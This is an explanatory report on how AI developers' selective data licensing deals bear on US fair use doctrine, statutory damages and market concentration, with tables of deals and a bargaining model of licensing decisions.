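# How selective data licensing deals affect fair use precedent and market concentration in AI

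## Copyright, fair use and the training of AI models

Selective data licensing is the practice of paying some copyright owners for their work while using the work of many others without payment. It has been common among AI developers since about 2023. Amazon agreed in May 2025 to pay the New York Times, and OpenAI, Microsoft, Google and Meta have also signed licensing deals. Several of these companies also argue in court that they owe nothing for training, because the American doctrine of fair use permits some copying without a licence. Courts had not settled that question as of 5 November 2026, according to *Where US Courts Stand on AI Training* (Williams, 2026).

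Data licensing deals can affect AI developers who never signed one. A US court deciding whether a use is fair may consider whether a market for licensing that use exists, and each deal is part of such a market. Developers without deals could then owe fees, which the smallest of them could find hardest to pay.

### Training and retrieval

Copyright gives its owner the exclusive rights to reproduce, distribute and adapt a work, and to perform or display it in public. Someone who copies original parts of a protected work without permission infringes the copyright unless a defence applies.

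Training an AI model involves a lot of copying. A model like the one behind ChatGPT is a mathematical function with billions of adjustable numbers, called weights, which start out random. Developers run examples through it, measure how far its output is from the expected output, adjust the weights slightly to shrink the gap, and repeat. According to the U.S. Copyright Office's *Copyright and Artificial Intelligence, Part 3* (2025), developers make copies when they download works, move them between storage systems, convert them to other formats and create filtered subsets. They copy the finished dataset again onto fast storage, and the training run briefly reproduces the works in batches as it feeds them to the model.

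Whether the finished weights also contain copies is a harder question. Models sometimes memorise passages and can reproduce them almost word for word. The Copyright Office considers that copying weights infringes only where the model has retained substantial protected expression from a particular work. The answer matters little here, because the earlier copies are enough to raise the issue of fair use. Lemley and Noti-Victor (2025) point out in *Anticompetitive Acquiescence* that no one disputes developers' internal copying of billions of works, so the lawsuits depend on fair use.

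Retrieval happens after training, when the system around the model fetches documents to help answer a user's question. In the Copyright Office's example, a user asks which show won the drama award at the 2024 Emmys. The assistant Claude writes a search query, a search engine runs it, the system pulls the full text of the top articles, and the model uses that text to answer. Some systems search the live web and others search a database that the developer filled in advance, but both kinds make copies.

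Training and retrieval raise different legal questions, and the Copyright Office says courts should consider them separately. Training uses an article once, alongside millions of others, to adjust the model's weights. Retrieval uses a particular article, often a recent one, to answer a question that might otherwise have sent a reader to the publisher's site, which is why news publishers worry about it most. A developer may also pay for one and not the other, so a contract for live access to a newspaper's stories is weak evidence that anyone pays to train on them.

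### The four factors

Fair use began as a doctrine made by judges, and Congress wrote it into the Copyright Act of 1976. The defendant has to prove it. The court weighs four factors, which the U.S. Copyright Office's *More Information on Fair Use* explains in plain terms:

1. The purpose and character of the use. Noncommercial uses fare better than commercial ones, and so do "transformative" uses, meaning those that contribute something of their own, serve a different end from the original and do not take its place.
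2. The nature of the work. Copying a novel or a song is harder to defend than copying a technical article, and copying unpublished work is harder still.
3. The amount taken, judged by quality as well as quantity. A short extract can be too much if it is the heart of the work, and courts have sometimes allowed the copying of a whole work.
4. The effect on the potential market for the work, or on its value.

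No formula combines them, and no percentage of a work is safe to copy.

In 2015 the federal appeals court in New York held that Google Books was fair use. Google had scanned whole books without permission and built a search tool that showed users short snippets. The court reasoned that searching books for a term serves a different purpose from reading them, and that the snippets gave the public only small parts of the text. It accepted that authors might lose some sales, as when a reader finds a historical fact in a snippet and never buys the book, but did not consider the loss meaningful.

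Andy Warhol's foundation lost a fair use case at the Supreme Court in 2023. Warhol had based a screenprint of the musician Prince on a photograph by Lynn Goldsmith, and decades later the foundation licensed the print to a magazine. The Court considered only that licence, not the making of the print. It held that the first factor went against the foundation because a picture of Prince in a magazine served substantially the same purpose as Goldsmith's photograph. The Court reviewed only that factor; the appeals court had already ruled for Goldsmith on all four.

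The amount copied does not by itself decide fair use cases. Google won after copying millions of books in full, while the Warhol Foundation lost over a single image. The Warhol ruling also requires courts to identify the specific use a plaintiff complains of, because the same copy can be fair for one purpose and unfair for another.

Licensing deals bear on the fourth fair use factor, market harm. The most obvious harm is a lost sale, when people take the copy instead of buying the original. Lemley and Noti-Victor observe that AI models rarely cause this harm by reproducing works, because their output seldom resembles any single work closely enough. But courts have increasingly accepted a second kind of harm, the loss of the licence fee that the rights holder would have collected for the disputed use, if a market for such licences exists or is developing. On Lemley and Noti-Victor's reading,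 the legality of training therefore depends largely on whether developers already pay for licences. They add that no such market existed when the first suits were filed in 2022.

### What losing would cost

Unlike an ordinary plaintiff, a copyright owner in the United States can recover damages without proving a loss. Under section 504 of the U.S. Code's *Title 17—Copyrights* (2024), a rights holder who wins may choose "statutory damages", which the court sets between $750 and $30,000 for each work. The maximum rises to $150,000 if the infringement was wilful, and the minimum drops to $200 if the infringer had no reason to know it was infringing. The total depends on the number of works infringed, not the number of copies made, and all the parts of a compilation count as one work. Samuelson and Wheatland, writing in the William & Mary Law Review, call the United States an outlier in offering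 such awards and complain that the law gives judges little guidance on how to choose an amount within the range.

Those sums suit a bar that plays one song without permission. They behave strangely at the scale of a training set. Suppose a developer loses a case over one million eligible books:

- at $750 each, it owes $750 million;
- at $30,000 each, it owes $30 billion;
- at $150,000 each, it owes $150 billion.

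The $750 million figure is the most realistic, since courts award $750 per work more often than any other sum, and it would still put most startups out of business.

Some published estimates run far higher. Multiplying $750 by the roughly two billion pictures used to train image models gives $1.5 trillion, but this is not a serious forecast because many of those works wouldn't qualify for statutory damages. Section 412 of the same U.S. Code title generally bars such damages unless the owner registered the work before the infringement began or within three months of publication, and hardly anyone registers a blog post or a holiday photograph. Lemley and Noti-Victor raise the prospect of trillions in damages but regard it as essentially impossible. They put the realistic count in the millions of works, which still means billions of dollars. The Copyright Office issues about 450,000 registrations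 a year. If a developer had copied one work for each registration over a decade, and all had been registered in time, the minimum damages would be about $3.4 billion.

The statute exempts libraries, archives and nonprofit educational institutions, but not startups or other companies, from statutory damages for copying that they reasonably believed to be fair use.

### How a ruling becomes a rule

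Most ways of ending a copyright dispute set no binding precedent. Federal copyright cases begin before a single district court judge, whose ruling binds the parties. Other judges, even in the same court, may find the reasoning persuasive but don't have to follow it. In June 2025, two judges of the federal district court in San Francisco ruled within two days of each other in cases against Anthropic and Meta. Both found the training before them to be fair use, but they disagreed about how to treat pirated books. Lee (2025), in *Testimony before the U.S. Senate Committee on the Judiciary*, distinguished what the judges decided from their dicta, the remarks they made along the way, which aren't binding but which other courts may adopt.

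A federal appeals court's published rulings bind the district courts in its region, or circuit, and can persuade courts elsewhere, while Supreme Court rulings bind them all. In *Thomson Reuters Enterprise Centre GmbH v. Ross Intelligence Inc* (2026), the Third Circuit rejected a fair use defence from a legal-search startup. Law360's *3rd Circ. Affirms Thomson Reuters' Westlaw AI Copyright Win* reported that this was the first American appellate ruling on whether AI training can be fair use. District judges in Delaware, New Jersey and Pennsylvania must now follow it, but judges in California and New York, where most of the large suits against AI developers are pending, need not.

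Even with binding precedent, courts can reach different results because fair use depends so heavily on the facts. Less than six months before it ruled against Ross, the Third Circuit sided with UpCodes, a website that republishes technical standards that governments have written into their building codes. According to Sterne Kessler's *Third Circuit Probes Fair Use in Thomson Reuters v. Ross Intelligence*, the court thought the copying was probably fair, even though it was verbatim, because UpCodes was telling the public what the law is.

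A settlement produces no ruling on fair use. It binds only the parties who sign it and, in a class action, the class members who did not opt out. This is true of the largest settlement so far, the $1.5 billion that Anthropic agreed to pay over its downloading of books. A private licence is a contract and also binds only its parties. A deal between OpenAI and a newspaper therefore imposes no formal obligation on a startup that had no part in it. The deal can affect the startup only indirectly, if a judge in a later case treats it as evidence of a market under the fourth fair use factor.

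### Concentration and barriers to entry

Market concentration is the degree to which a few firms account for most of a market's sales. Antitrust agencies usually measure it by squaring each firm's percentage share and adding the squares. A market split equally among ten firms scores 1,000, and one split equally among four scores 2,500. A high score does not prove wrongdoing, since a firm can grow large by making a better product.

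Economists have argued for decades over what counts as a barrier to entry. In the 1950s, Joe Bain counted any advantage over newcomers that lets established firms keep prices above the competitive level without attracting new rivals. In the 1960s, George Stigler defined the term more narrowly, as a cost that entrants must bear but incumbents did not.

Suppose every developer had to spend $50 million a year on licences. Stigler would see no barrier to entry, whatever the price, because incumbents would pay the same as everyone else. Bain might well see one, because a company with billions in revenue can raise $50 million far more easily than a company with none. However, Lemley and Noti-Victor stress that OpenAI and a few others first trained without paying, while later arrivals would have to pay before they start. That would be a barrier even by Stigler's definition, unless the incumbents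 end up paying for their past copying too, which Lemley and Noti-Victor concede settlements may require.

Cooper, Martens and colleagues (2025) argue in *The Law and Economics of Generative AI and Copyright* that unsettled law already raises barriers to entry, because it favours companies with large legal teams. They also think that exclusive deals concentrate access to data. A fair test of how licensing affects small developers has to compare it with the legal uncertainty they face now, rather than with free training data for everyone.

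### The argument in four claims

Concern that licensing could entrench large companies predates most of the deals. When the Copyright Office asked for comments in 2023, a16z, a venture capital firm with a financial stake in AI startups, predicted "far less competition" if developers had to bear copyright costs. The Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, warned that only companies with their own large image collections, or deals with someone who had one, would be able to compete. Lemley and Noti-Victor argue that a company may accept a burden it could avoid because the burden falls more heavily on its competitors, which they call anticompetitive acquiescence. Lemley discloses that he represents the image-model company Stability AI in a pending case and has represented Meta and Google.

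Spelled out, the argument makes four claims:

1. Deals between developers and rights holders create a market for licensing AI training data.
2. Courts count that market against fair use, under the fourth factor.
3. The disputes that reach judgment are not a fair sample of all disputes, and they tilt the rule further towards payment.
4. The resulting costs fall hardest on small developers.

The claim about which disputes reach judgment strengthens the argument but is not essential to it. The other three claims must all be true. If courts decline to treat the deals as evidence of a market, the deals do not change the law. If courts do treat them that way but small developers never have to pay, the law changes without affecting competition. Shishene Jing argues for this last possibility in ProMarket's *Fears of "Anticompetitive Acquiescence" in AI Copyright Do Not Survive Empiricism* (2026),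 on the grounds that rights holders have little reason to sue startups with no cash.

None of the four claims depends on what the developers intend. A company that signs a licence only to get clean data or avoid a lawsuit adds to the licensing market just as much as one that hopes to burden its rivals.

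## What the deals grant, what they cost and who signs them

The argument starts from the claim that deals between developers and rights holders create a market for training data. Whether they do depends on what the developers are buying. A contract may grant any combination of four things:

- permission to copy works in order to train a model;
- permission to retrieve works and to display summaries or extracts of them;
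- technical access, such as entry to a paywalled archive or a live data feed;
- a release from legal claims over past copying.

### Telling the four apart

Some contracts mainly grant one kind of use. Press Gazette, a trade publication that tracks AI deals and lawsuits, reports that OpenAI licensed the archive of the Associated Press (AP), a news agency, in July 2023 to train its models. A 2025 contract between Le Monde and Perplexity, an AI search company, covers answers with links to the newspaper but not training. Google's 2025 deal with the AP provides a feed of real-time information for Google's Gemini chatbot.

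In its settlement over downloaded books, Anthropic paid for a release from legal claims. Oderinwale and Kazlauskas (2026) list the settlement in a table of 24 data deals in *The Economics of AI Training Data*, but note that it requires Anthropic to delete data, which a licence would have let the company keep using.

Larger contracts tend to combine access to content, permission to train on it and permission to use it in output. Under the Financial Times's 2024 deal, described in Columbia Journalism Review's *Licensing deals litigation raise raft of familiar questions*, OpenAI gets the newspaper's free and paywalled articles, may train on them, and may answer ChatGPT users with summaries that link back. The companies did not publish the price, and even a published price would not show how much of it was for training. Public Knowledge's *Is There a Middle Ground in the Tug of War* says that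 with news deals generally, outsiders often can't tell which of the three a developer is paying for.

The copyright scholar Matthew Sag doubts that any of the well-known deals is purely about getting copyright permission for training. He points out that developers have good reasons to pay for access even if copyright is no obstacle. Programs that scrape websites break when a site changes its layout, while an official data feed keeps working. A developer with permission also avoids the risk of being sued for breaching the site's terms of service.

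Sag argues that copyright still matters, but often for reasons other than ordinary training. On some readings of fair use, a developer that uses paywalled work can claim the defence only if its access was authorised. Retrieval adds another risk, because a model that has just fetched a news story is fairly likely to quote or closely paraphrase it.

According to Press Gazette, Axel Springer, the German owner of Politico and Business Insider, allows OpenAI to train on its content, and News Corp's deal with OpenAI covers use of its content in the company's language models. Sag describes both deals as a fee for paywalled access plus a licence to deliver summaries, which seems too narrow, though Sag accepts that some deals include permission to train. Because the contracts are secret, outsiders can't tell how much weight the parties gave to that permission.

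### What Reddit sold

Reddit is a good test of these distinctions because it sold data whose copyright it did not own. In February 2024, Google agreed to pay a reported $60 million a year to train on Reddit's content, and OpenAI signed a deal with Reddit that May.

Reddit's users keep the copyright in their posts and grant the company a broad but non-exclusive licence that lets it sublicense the posts for AI training. As Sag explains, a non-exclusive licensee has no standing to sue for infringement under the Copyright Act. Reddit therefore could not have sued Google or OpenAI for infringing its users' copyright, and had no such claim to release.

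Reddit could sell reliable access to a very large and constantly growing archive, and it could pass on its users' permission. That permission gives a developer a defense against any Reddit user who sues. But Sag is probably right that the deals were more about access than copyright. Consistent with that view, when Reddit sued Anthropic in June 2025, it complained that Anthropic had accessed the site more than 100,000 times after Reddit asked it to keep its bots away.

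The $60 million figure is one of the most often quoted prices in this market, but it is poor evidence of what a copyright licence for training costs. It is also small for Reddit. The Straits Times' *Reddit stock rout on lack of AI deals* (2026) put Reddit's second-quarter revenue for 2026 at $805 million, so Google's payments would be less than 2% of it. Investors evidently hoped for more, as the shares fell 21% after Reddit announced no new data deals.

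### The record since 2023

Press Gazette gives a price, or at least a way of calculating one, for only a few deals. These are the main ones, together with the AP's, which came first among news publishers:

| Date | Developer | Rights holder | What the deal covers | Reported price |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| July 2023 | OpenAI | Associated Press | Training on the archive back to 1985 | Undisclosed |
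| February 2024 | Google | Reddit | Training on users' posts | About $60 million a year |
| May 2024 | Microsoft | Informa | Access to academic content and data | Over $10 million at first, then three annual payments |
| May 2024 | OpenAI | News Corp | Use of news content in OpenAI's models | More than $250 million over five years |
| May 2025 | Amazon | New York Times | Training, plus summaries and short excerpts in Alexa and other products | $20–25 million a year |
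| March 2026 | Amazon | Reach | Content for the Nova model and for Alexa's answers | Depends on usage |
| March 2026 | Meta | News Corp | Use of archives and retrieval of new stories | Up to $50 million a year for at least three years |

News Corp, which owns The Wall Street Journal and The Times of London, is an exception to the usual deal size. In 2024, OpenAI was reportedly offering most news organisations between $1 million and $5 million a year. The British magazine publisher Future told investors that its OpenAI deal was "not financially material".

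The headline sums are also hard to compare, because developers often pay partly in kind. Oderinwale and Kazlauskas note that News Corp receives OpenAI credits as well as cash. They argue that the credits tie the two companies together, because a publisher that builds OpenAI's technology into its own systems will find it costly to leave. Axios, an American news company, received money to open four local newsrooms, along with the use of OpenAI's software.

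Several more developers signed deals in the autumn of 2026. Anthropic had held out longest among the large American developers, arguing that fair use allowed it to scrape publishers' sites. In November, Ehsan (2026) reported in *Anthropic Just Paid a News Publisher for the First Time* that Anthropic had reached an agreement with the AP. Under the terms given in 凤凰网's *被网站“断粮”，Anthropic首次掏钱买新闻内容授权* (2026), the Claude chatbot could show the AP's live results on the night of the US midterm elections, with credit. Neither side disclosed the price or the length of the contract. Some publishers had blocked Anthropic's crawlers to make it negotiate, and Claude had struggled to answer questions about recent events. The deal covers access and display, and does not suggest that Anthropic has changed its position on training.

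Apple offered more than 20 news organisations a partnership covering its Siri assistant, again on undisclosed financial terms, according to Editor and Publisher's *Apple strikes AI deals with national, international and local news publishers*. Yahoo became the first company to take a new collective licence, Deck (2026) reported in *Yahoo becomes first licensee of “Spotify-like” collective AI content licensing model*. At the end of November Condé Nast, the publisher of Vogue and The New Yorker, agreed a multi-year deal with Meta.

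In December 2025 Google began a pilot programme with publishers including The Guardian and The Washington Post. Press Gazette believes that the publishers get cash and Google gets wider rights to display their work, but says these are not licensing deals. Google describes the arrangements as an extension of its existing commercial partnerships.

Most of the recent deals concern retrieval. Press Gazette's list had 41 entries at the end of May 2026, some of them covering several publishers. Judging by its descriptions, only about nine clearly include training: seven OpenAI deals from 2023 and 2024, Amazon's contract with the New York Times, and a research licence that let Synthesia, a video company, experiment with Shutterstock's library. A few entries are too vague to classify, and a secret contract may grant more than was announced. Still, the market for news in AI answers is much better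 documented than the market for news as training data.

*AI, press and licensing* (Burns, Watson and colleagues, 2024), a report from the research firm Enders Analysis, gave reasons to expect this. Any one publisher's archive adds very little to a training set, and developers had usually trained on it before negotiations began. But a chatbot needs new articles every day to answer questions about current news. Publishers can withhold those future articles, but they cannot easily remove an old one from a model that has already trained on it.

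### Are the deals exclusive?

An exclusive licence stops a rights holder from selling the same permission to anyone else. If large developers signed such licences, smaller ones might be unable to buy the best data at any price. Commentators often raise this possibility. Public Knowledge, for instance, lists exclusivity among the reasons a developer might want a deal, but gives no example of a contract that includes it.

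Oderinwale and Kazlauskas mark three of their 24 deals as exclusive. Two are corporate acquisitions, one of a 49% stake in the data company Scale AI and the other of the software company Informatica. The third, and the only content licence, is News Corp's with OpenAI. They say that exclusivity raised its price, but they do not quote the exclusivity term. News Corp has since licensed archive and new material from its British and American titles to Meta, so any exclusive rights OpenAI had must have been narrow or short enough to allow that.

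There is stronger evidence that the deals are non-exclusive. Informa announced that its Microsoft deal was non-exclusive. Reddit licensed its data to Google and OpenAI within months. The AP has licensed content to OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, and its chief revenue officer told Digiday that it had also joined Microsoft's pay-per-use marketplace. Condé Nast had deals with OpenAI and Amazon before the Meta deal that Davies (2026) reported in *Condé Nast strikes AI licensing deal with Meta*.

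Sellers often license to more than one buyer. Press Gazette's list names 37 sellers, counting each renamed company once, and at least 17 of them are listed with two or more buyers. The Financial Times is listed with four.

A publisher that sells content to several developers can still give one of them exclusive rights. It could grant one developer the sole right to train on its archive and sell daily news to the others, and outsiders would see only that it had signed several contracts. Future exclusive deals also remain possible. Public Knowledge reports that the judge in the US government's case over Google's search monopoly declined to prohibit agreements that give Google exclusive access to publishers' content.

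Burns and colleagues cite a report that the AP negotiated a different kind of protection in its OpenAI contract, a "most-favoured-nation" clause that lets it reopen its terms if another news organisation gets a better deal. Such a clause leaves the AP free to sell to anyone, but it could make OpenAI more reluctant to pay other publishers generously, since it might then have to pay the AP more too.

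Cooper and colleagues' worry that exclusive contracts will concentrate access to data therefore has little support in the record so far. However, a non-exclusive contract leaves the seller free to deal with other developers but does not oblige the seller to do so, or to offer them a price they can afford.

### A study of 73 deals

Jia, Oala and colleagues (2026) tried to look at the market as a whole in *A Sustainable AI Economy Needs Data Deals That Work for Generators*. They gathered 73 publicly disclosed data deals from news reports, company announcements and public filings, and checked them against existing lists. For each deal, they recorded the buyer, seller, year, type of data, any known price, and whether the people who produced the data received a share of the revenue.

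The most striking result was the secrecy of the deals. No price was found for 57 of the 73, and the buyer was undisclosed in eight. OpenAI was the buyer in 24 deals, compared with six for Google. News was the most common type of data, with 26 deals, followed by images with 16.

Six of the deals shared revenue with what the study calls data generators. Only four of these involve individual creators, namely contributors to Adobe's stock library, voice actors, musicians and book authors. The other two are programmes in which Perplexity and ProRata, a startup with its own AI search engine, share revenue with news publishers, who decide whether to pass any of it on to their journalists.

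Oderinwale and Kazlauskas count creators' pay differently and find that 7 of their 24 deals compensate the original creator. HarperCollins, for example, licensed non-fiction books to Microsoft at $5,000 a title and split the money equally with the authors. Le Monde agreed to give its journalists 25% of its AI licensing revenue, which Oderinwale and Kazlauskas credit to union pressure. Reddit gave its users none of the money from its deals.

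Jia and colleagues put the total disclosed value of the deals at $677.3 million. The figure is a poor measure of the market's size because they took the lowest figure where sources gave a range, and added up payments that cover different periods. The total includes five years of News Corp's fees from OpenAI but only one year of Reddit's from Google. News Corp accounts for more than a third of it. Amazon's deal with the New York Times is not counted, because the study lists its price as undisclosed.

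The count of 73 also includes four disputes in litigation, among them the New York Times's case against OpenAI, and several entries the study marks as unclear. Two more entries are agreements from 2016 and 2017 that gave DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, access to British hospital data and have little bearing on copyright. Removing the four lawsuits barely changes the share of deals with no public price, which falls from 78% to 77% (53 of 69).

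The sample's omissions are a larger problem. Jia and colleagues acknowledge that many transactions are confidential and that their list leans towards large, English-language and American deals. It also ends in 2025, before Meta's agreement with News Corp and any later deals. A small licence between a startup and a specialist publisher could easily go unnoticed, so the study can't show how rare such licences are.

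### Who is left out

Counts of "news brands" make the market look broader than it is, because one contract can cover many brands. Gannett's 2025 deal with Perplexity, for example, covers USA Today and more than 200 local titles, all owned by Gannett. *Platforms and Publishers*, a tracker last updated in February 2025, listed 100 confirmed deals involving 704 brands.

Burns and colleagues warned in April 2024 that small publishers could miss out on deals. They argued that the AP got the first one because it produces accurate news quickly and in large quantities. A local newspaper has less to offer a company that sells the same chatbot everywhere, and opinion columns are easy to replace. Lawsuits give large publishers some leverage, but few small publishers can afford to threaten one.

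Two years later, Courtney Radsch described much the same pattern in The Capitol Forum's *Transcript of Conference Call on AI Licensing Markets and Platform Power* (2026). Radsch co-wrote the report *Same Gatekeepers, New Tollbooths* for the Center for Journalism and Liberty at the Open Markets Institute. She said that large publishers and platforms deal directly with AI companies, that intermediaries are trying to serve other publishers, and that many local, regional, ethnic and non-English-language media outlets receive nothing. Her institute campaigns against monopolies and she favours government intervention, but her description matches the lists of deals.

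A publisher's country also affects whether it gets a deal. An interviewee told the Reuters Institute that OpenAI appears to sign one deal per country, usually with the largest publisher. In January 2025, Indian news companies asked to join a lawsuit against OpenAI, complaining that it had partners in other countries but none in India. In Denmark, a body representing publishers sued OpenAI in February 2026, saying the company had refused to negotiate seriously.

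Sag points out that any single book or post adds almost nothing to a model, so negotiating with an individual author would cost more than the work is worth to the developer. Developers therefore deal with companies that control large collections. Some intermediaries are trying to bring in smaller rights holders. The News/Media Alliance, an American trade association, agreed in March 2026 that its 2,200 members could opt into a licence with Bria, which makes image-generation systems. Publishers' income will depend on how often Bria's customers use their content, so a small newspaper may not earn much.

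The buyers are a much smaller group than the sellers. Press Gazette's 41 entries involve only ten of them:

| Buyer | Entries |
|---|---|
| OpenAI | 17 |
| Perplexity | 5 |
| Microsoft | 4 |
| ProRata | 4 |
| Amazon | 3 |
| Meta | 3 |
| Google | 2 |
| Bria, Mistral and Synthesia | 1 each |

OpenAI, Microsoft, Amazon, Meta and Google account for 29 of the 41 entries. No university or non-profit research group appears. An entry can stand for one publisher or for hundreds, so these figures measure how often a company appears in licensing news better than how much content it has bought.

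Smaller developers do sign licences, especially for specialised products. Jia and colleagues list the video company Runway's deal with Getty Images, and a deal between the publisher of the New England Journal of Medicine and OpenEvidence, which answers doctors' questions. Some young companies avoid large fixed fees by sharing revenue instead. ProRata promises publishers half of the revenue from answers that use their work, and Perplexity promised to share advertising income when it launched its publisher programme.

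A developer may be absent from these lists because it cannot afford a licence, relies on fair use, trains on public data, or has signed a contract that nobody has reported. A seller that licenses to one developer may also still sue another. Condé Nast, The Atlantic and Vox Media had signed with OpenAI before they joined other publishers in suing Cohere, a much smaller Canadian developer, in February 2025.

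## Why a developer pays before the law is settled

A developer that licenses a newspaper's archive for training also gets protection against a lawsuit from that newspaper. In that respect, the licence is like settling a lawsuit before it is filed. Economists have a simple model of when two sides will settle and for how much. Applied to AI licences, it explains why a developer might pay for something it could probably take for free, and why a developer with many other claims to defend might refuse.

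### The bargaining range

Suppose a publisher could sue a developer for $100 million. Both sides think the developer has a 30% chance of losing, and a lawsuit would cost each of them $10 million in legal fees. (A court can order the loser of a copyright case to pay the winner's lawyers, but neither side can count on that, so assume that each pays its own.)

If the case goes to court, the developer expects to lose $30 million (30% of $100 million) and spend another $10 million on lawyers, so it is better off with any licence that costs less than $40 million. The publisher expects to win $30 million but must spend $10 million to get it, so it is better off with any price above $20 million. Any price between $20 million and $40 million therefore suits both.

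More generally, if *p* is the chance that the developer loses and *D* is the amount at stake:

- the developer will pay at most *pD* plus its own legal costs;
- the rights holder will accept at least *pD* minus its own legal costs.

The gap between the least a rights holder would accept for a licence and the most a developer would pay equals their combined legal costs, which they save by staying out of court. If the developer is more likely to lose, both figures rise but the gap stays the same. At a 60% chance of losing, for example, the range would run from $50 million to $70 million.

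The final price depends on each side's alternatives to a deal. Padilla and Prasad (2025), in *Demystifying licensing debates*, draw on their work as economic consultants in licensing disputes over mobile phone patents. They argue that AI developers can walk away from a rights holder that asks too much, by using other content or doing without. They also note that a buyer has little reason to hurry or pay much if it is already using the work while it negotiates.

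Some rights holders can't credibly threaten to sue. An author with a $1 million claim and a 30% chance of winning would collect $300,000 on average, so a lawsuit that costs $10 million isn't worth bringing. Unless the author can join a class action, the developer can safely offer nothing.

### The cost to other cases

Now suppose the developer also faces $5 billion of claims from other rights holders, who can use the new licence as evidence that a market for training data exists. If the licence raises the developer's chance of losing those claims by one percentage point, it costs the developer an expected $50 million. That is more than the $40 million the developer saves by avoiding the publisher's lawsuit, so it wouldn't sign even if the licence were free.

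A deal is possible only if the harm it does to the developer's other cases is less than the two sides' combined legal costs, which are $20 million here. With $5 billion at stake in those cases, a deal is impossible if it would raise the developer's chance of losing them by more than 0.4 percentage points.

Refusing the licence could also affect the developer's other cases, because the publisher might sue, and the result could help or hurt the developer in those cases. Suppose losing to the publisher would raise the developer's chance of losing the other claims by seven percentage points, and winning would lower it by three. If the developer has a 30% chance of losing to the publisher and a 70% chance of winning, the expected effects cancel out.

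The licence creates evidence that may benefit the publisher, so the publisher might accept a lower price. Gibson (2007), in *Risk Aversion and Rights Accretion in Intellectual Property Law*, argues that it is almost always in a rights holder's interest to license a use that might be fair, because the licence can later help show that it isn't. But most of the benefit goes to other rights holders. A publisher with $500 million of claims against other developers would gain only $5 million from a one-percentage-point increase in its chance of winning them. It could lower its minimum price from $20 million to $15 million, which wouldn't be enough to make the deal possible.

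OpenAI pays News Corp for a licence while fighting the New York Times in court, even though a developer with many pending lawsuits should be reluctant to buy licences. *Agentic Copyright, Data Scraping & AI Governance* (Jurcys and Fenwick, 2026) cites counts of roughly 280 content deals worldwide and 97 American copyright suits against AI companies by spring 2026. Lemley and Noti-Victor argue that a wish to avoid lawsuits can't fully explain the deals, since the same companies are fighting dozens of cases with potentially much greater damages.

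At least one developer had noticed the problem. *Plaintiffs’ Reply to Motion for Partial Summary Judgment* (2025), filed by authors who sued Meta, quotes an internal Meta document saying that if the company licensed a single book, "we won't be able to lean into the fair use strategy". The plaintiffs' lawyers chose the quotation to help their case, and one remark doesn't prove that avoiding licenses was company policy. Indeed, the same brief says that Meta signed four small book deals in 2023.

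### Risk aversion and investors

A risk-averse company will pay more than its expected loss to avoid a gamble. Gibson's examples come mostly from film and publishing, where people often buy licences they may not need because fair use is hard to predict and the penalties for infringement are severe. Even a film-maker with an 80% chance of winning in court may prefer to pay for a licence. Investors, distributors and insurers also push film-makers to buy licences, since any of them can refuse to back a film that might attract a lawsuit. Film-makers filling in one insurance application had to consider how likely a claim was, whether or not it had merit. According to Gibson, one film that reportedly cost $218 to make needed another $230,000 in licence fees before a distributor would take it.

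Gibson later decided that he had overemphasized risk aversion. In *Rights Accretion Redux* (2020), he points out that legal fees, statutory damages and the threat of an injunction can persuade even a company that doesn't mind risk to buy a licence. He advises his own consulting clients to buy one even when he is fairly confident that they would win in court.

However, a film-maker can usually license everything in the film that might prompt a lawsuit, while an AI developer that signs with one publisher still faces nearly all the claims it faced before. In the example, the licence removes a $100 million claim and makes $5 billion of other claims harder to defend against. A risk-averse developer should like that trade even less than a risk-neutral one, because the risk that grows is much larger than the one that goes away. The deal works only if the developer would pay $70 million to avoid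 a lawsuit with an expected cost of $40 million, while not worrying about the extra risk in its other cases.

Investors who want certainty have the same problem. They might value licences that covered most of a company's training data, but a deal with one publisher does little to reassure them.

The threat of an injunction does little to change this, because a licence from one publisher doesn't stop other rights holders from seeking one. Lemley and Noti-Victor think that developers who lost on fair use would probably have to throw away their models and start again, which could cost far more than damages. But the threat may be smaller than that suggests. The judge in *Kadrey v. Meta Platforms, Inc.* (U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, 2025) expected that a developer who lost would often have to pay for a licence, and would have to stop only if it couldn't or wouldn't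 pay.

### Access, retrieval and reputation

Developers also buy things that winning a lawsuit wouldn't give them. Suppose the publisher's licence includes a clean, reliable feed of new articles worth $60 million to the developer. The most the developer would pay rises from minus $10 million to $50 million, so a deal is possible again at any price from $20 million to $50 million. The feed would only have to be worth $30 million to make a deal possible.

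Meta's records show how much access can matter. In October 2022 it downloaded Library Genesis (LibGen), a large collection of pirated books, to find out whether books were worth licensing. It then negotiated with several major publishers, and its head of generative AI discussed spending up to $100 million. In spring 2023, after the talks stalled and the question went up to Mark Zuckerberg, Meta decided to train on the pirated books instead. A Meta engineer testified that the company didn't need to go ahead with one purchase because 90% of the material was already in LibGen.

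The authors who sued Meta say it stopped trying to buy licences because it preferred free books. The court also described practical obstacles: publishers generally didn't own the right to license books for AI training, which belonged to the individual authors, and only one publisher quoted a price. Both explanations are probably partly true. Difficult negotiations made licences less attractive, and LibGen gave Meta an alternative.

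Meta later returned to licensing. The brief describes a June 2024 strategy document that called for 10–20% of the text for Llama 4 to come from licences. But Meta planned to approach only the publishers with the most material it hadn't already pirated or scraped. That suggests it was mainly paying for books it couldn't get elsewhere. If it had mainly wanted protection from lawsuits, it would have had at least as much reason to license the books it had already copied.

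Retrieval deals fit the model for a slightly different reason, which is that a licence for retrieval is weaker evidence of a market for training. The greater legal risk of retrieval doesn't by itself make a deal easier, because it raises the publisher's minimum price as much as the developer's maximum. Suppose a retrieval licence raises the developer's chance of losing the other claims by only 0.2 percentage points, at an expected cost of $10 million. If the developer had a 60% chance of losing the retrieval case, it could pay up to $60 million, and the publisher would accept anything above $50 million.

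Access and retrieval together probably explain most of the recent news deals. They are less convincing as reasons for a deal that mainly covers training on an archive the developer already has.

Reputation is another possible motive. Jurcys and Fenwick suggest that licences reduce legal risk and also help developers present themselves as ethical. In the example, the good publicity would have to be worth at least $30 million to justify the deal. That may be plausible for a company that sells to publishers, film studios or governments, but there is little direct evidence of how much developers value such publicity. Publicity also has a drawback, since other rights holders can easily find and cite a widely announced licence.

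### One more licence

The simplest explanation is that the developer believes its licence will have little effect on its chance of losing in court. By 2026, plaintiffs could already cite hundreds of deals. If another one raised the developer's chance of losing the $5 billion by only 0.01 percentage points, the expected cost would be $500,000, and the developer could still pay up to $39.5 million for the licence.

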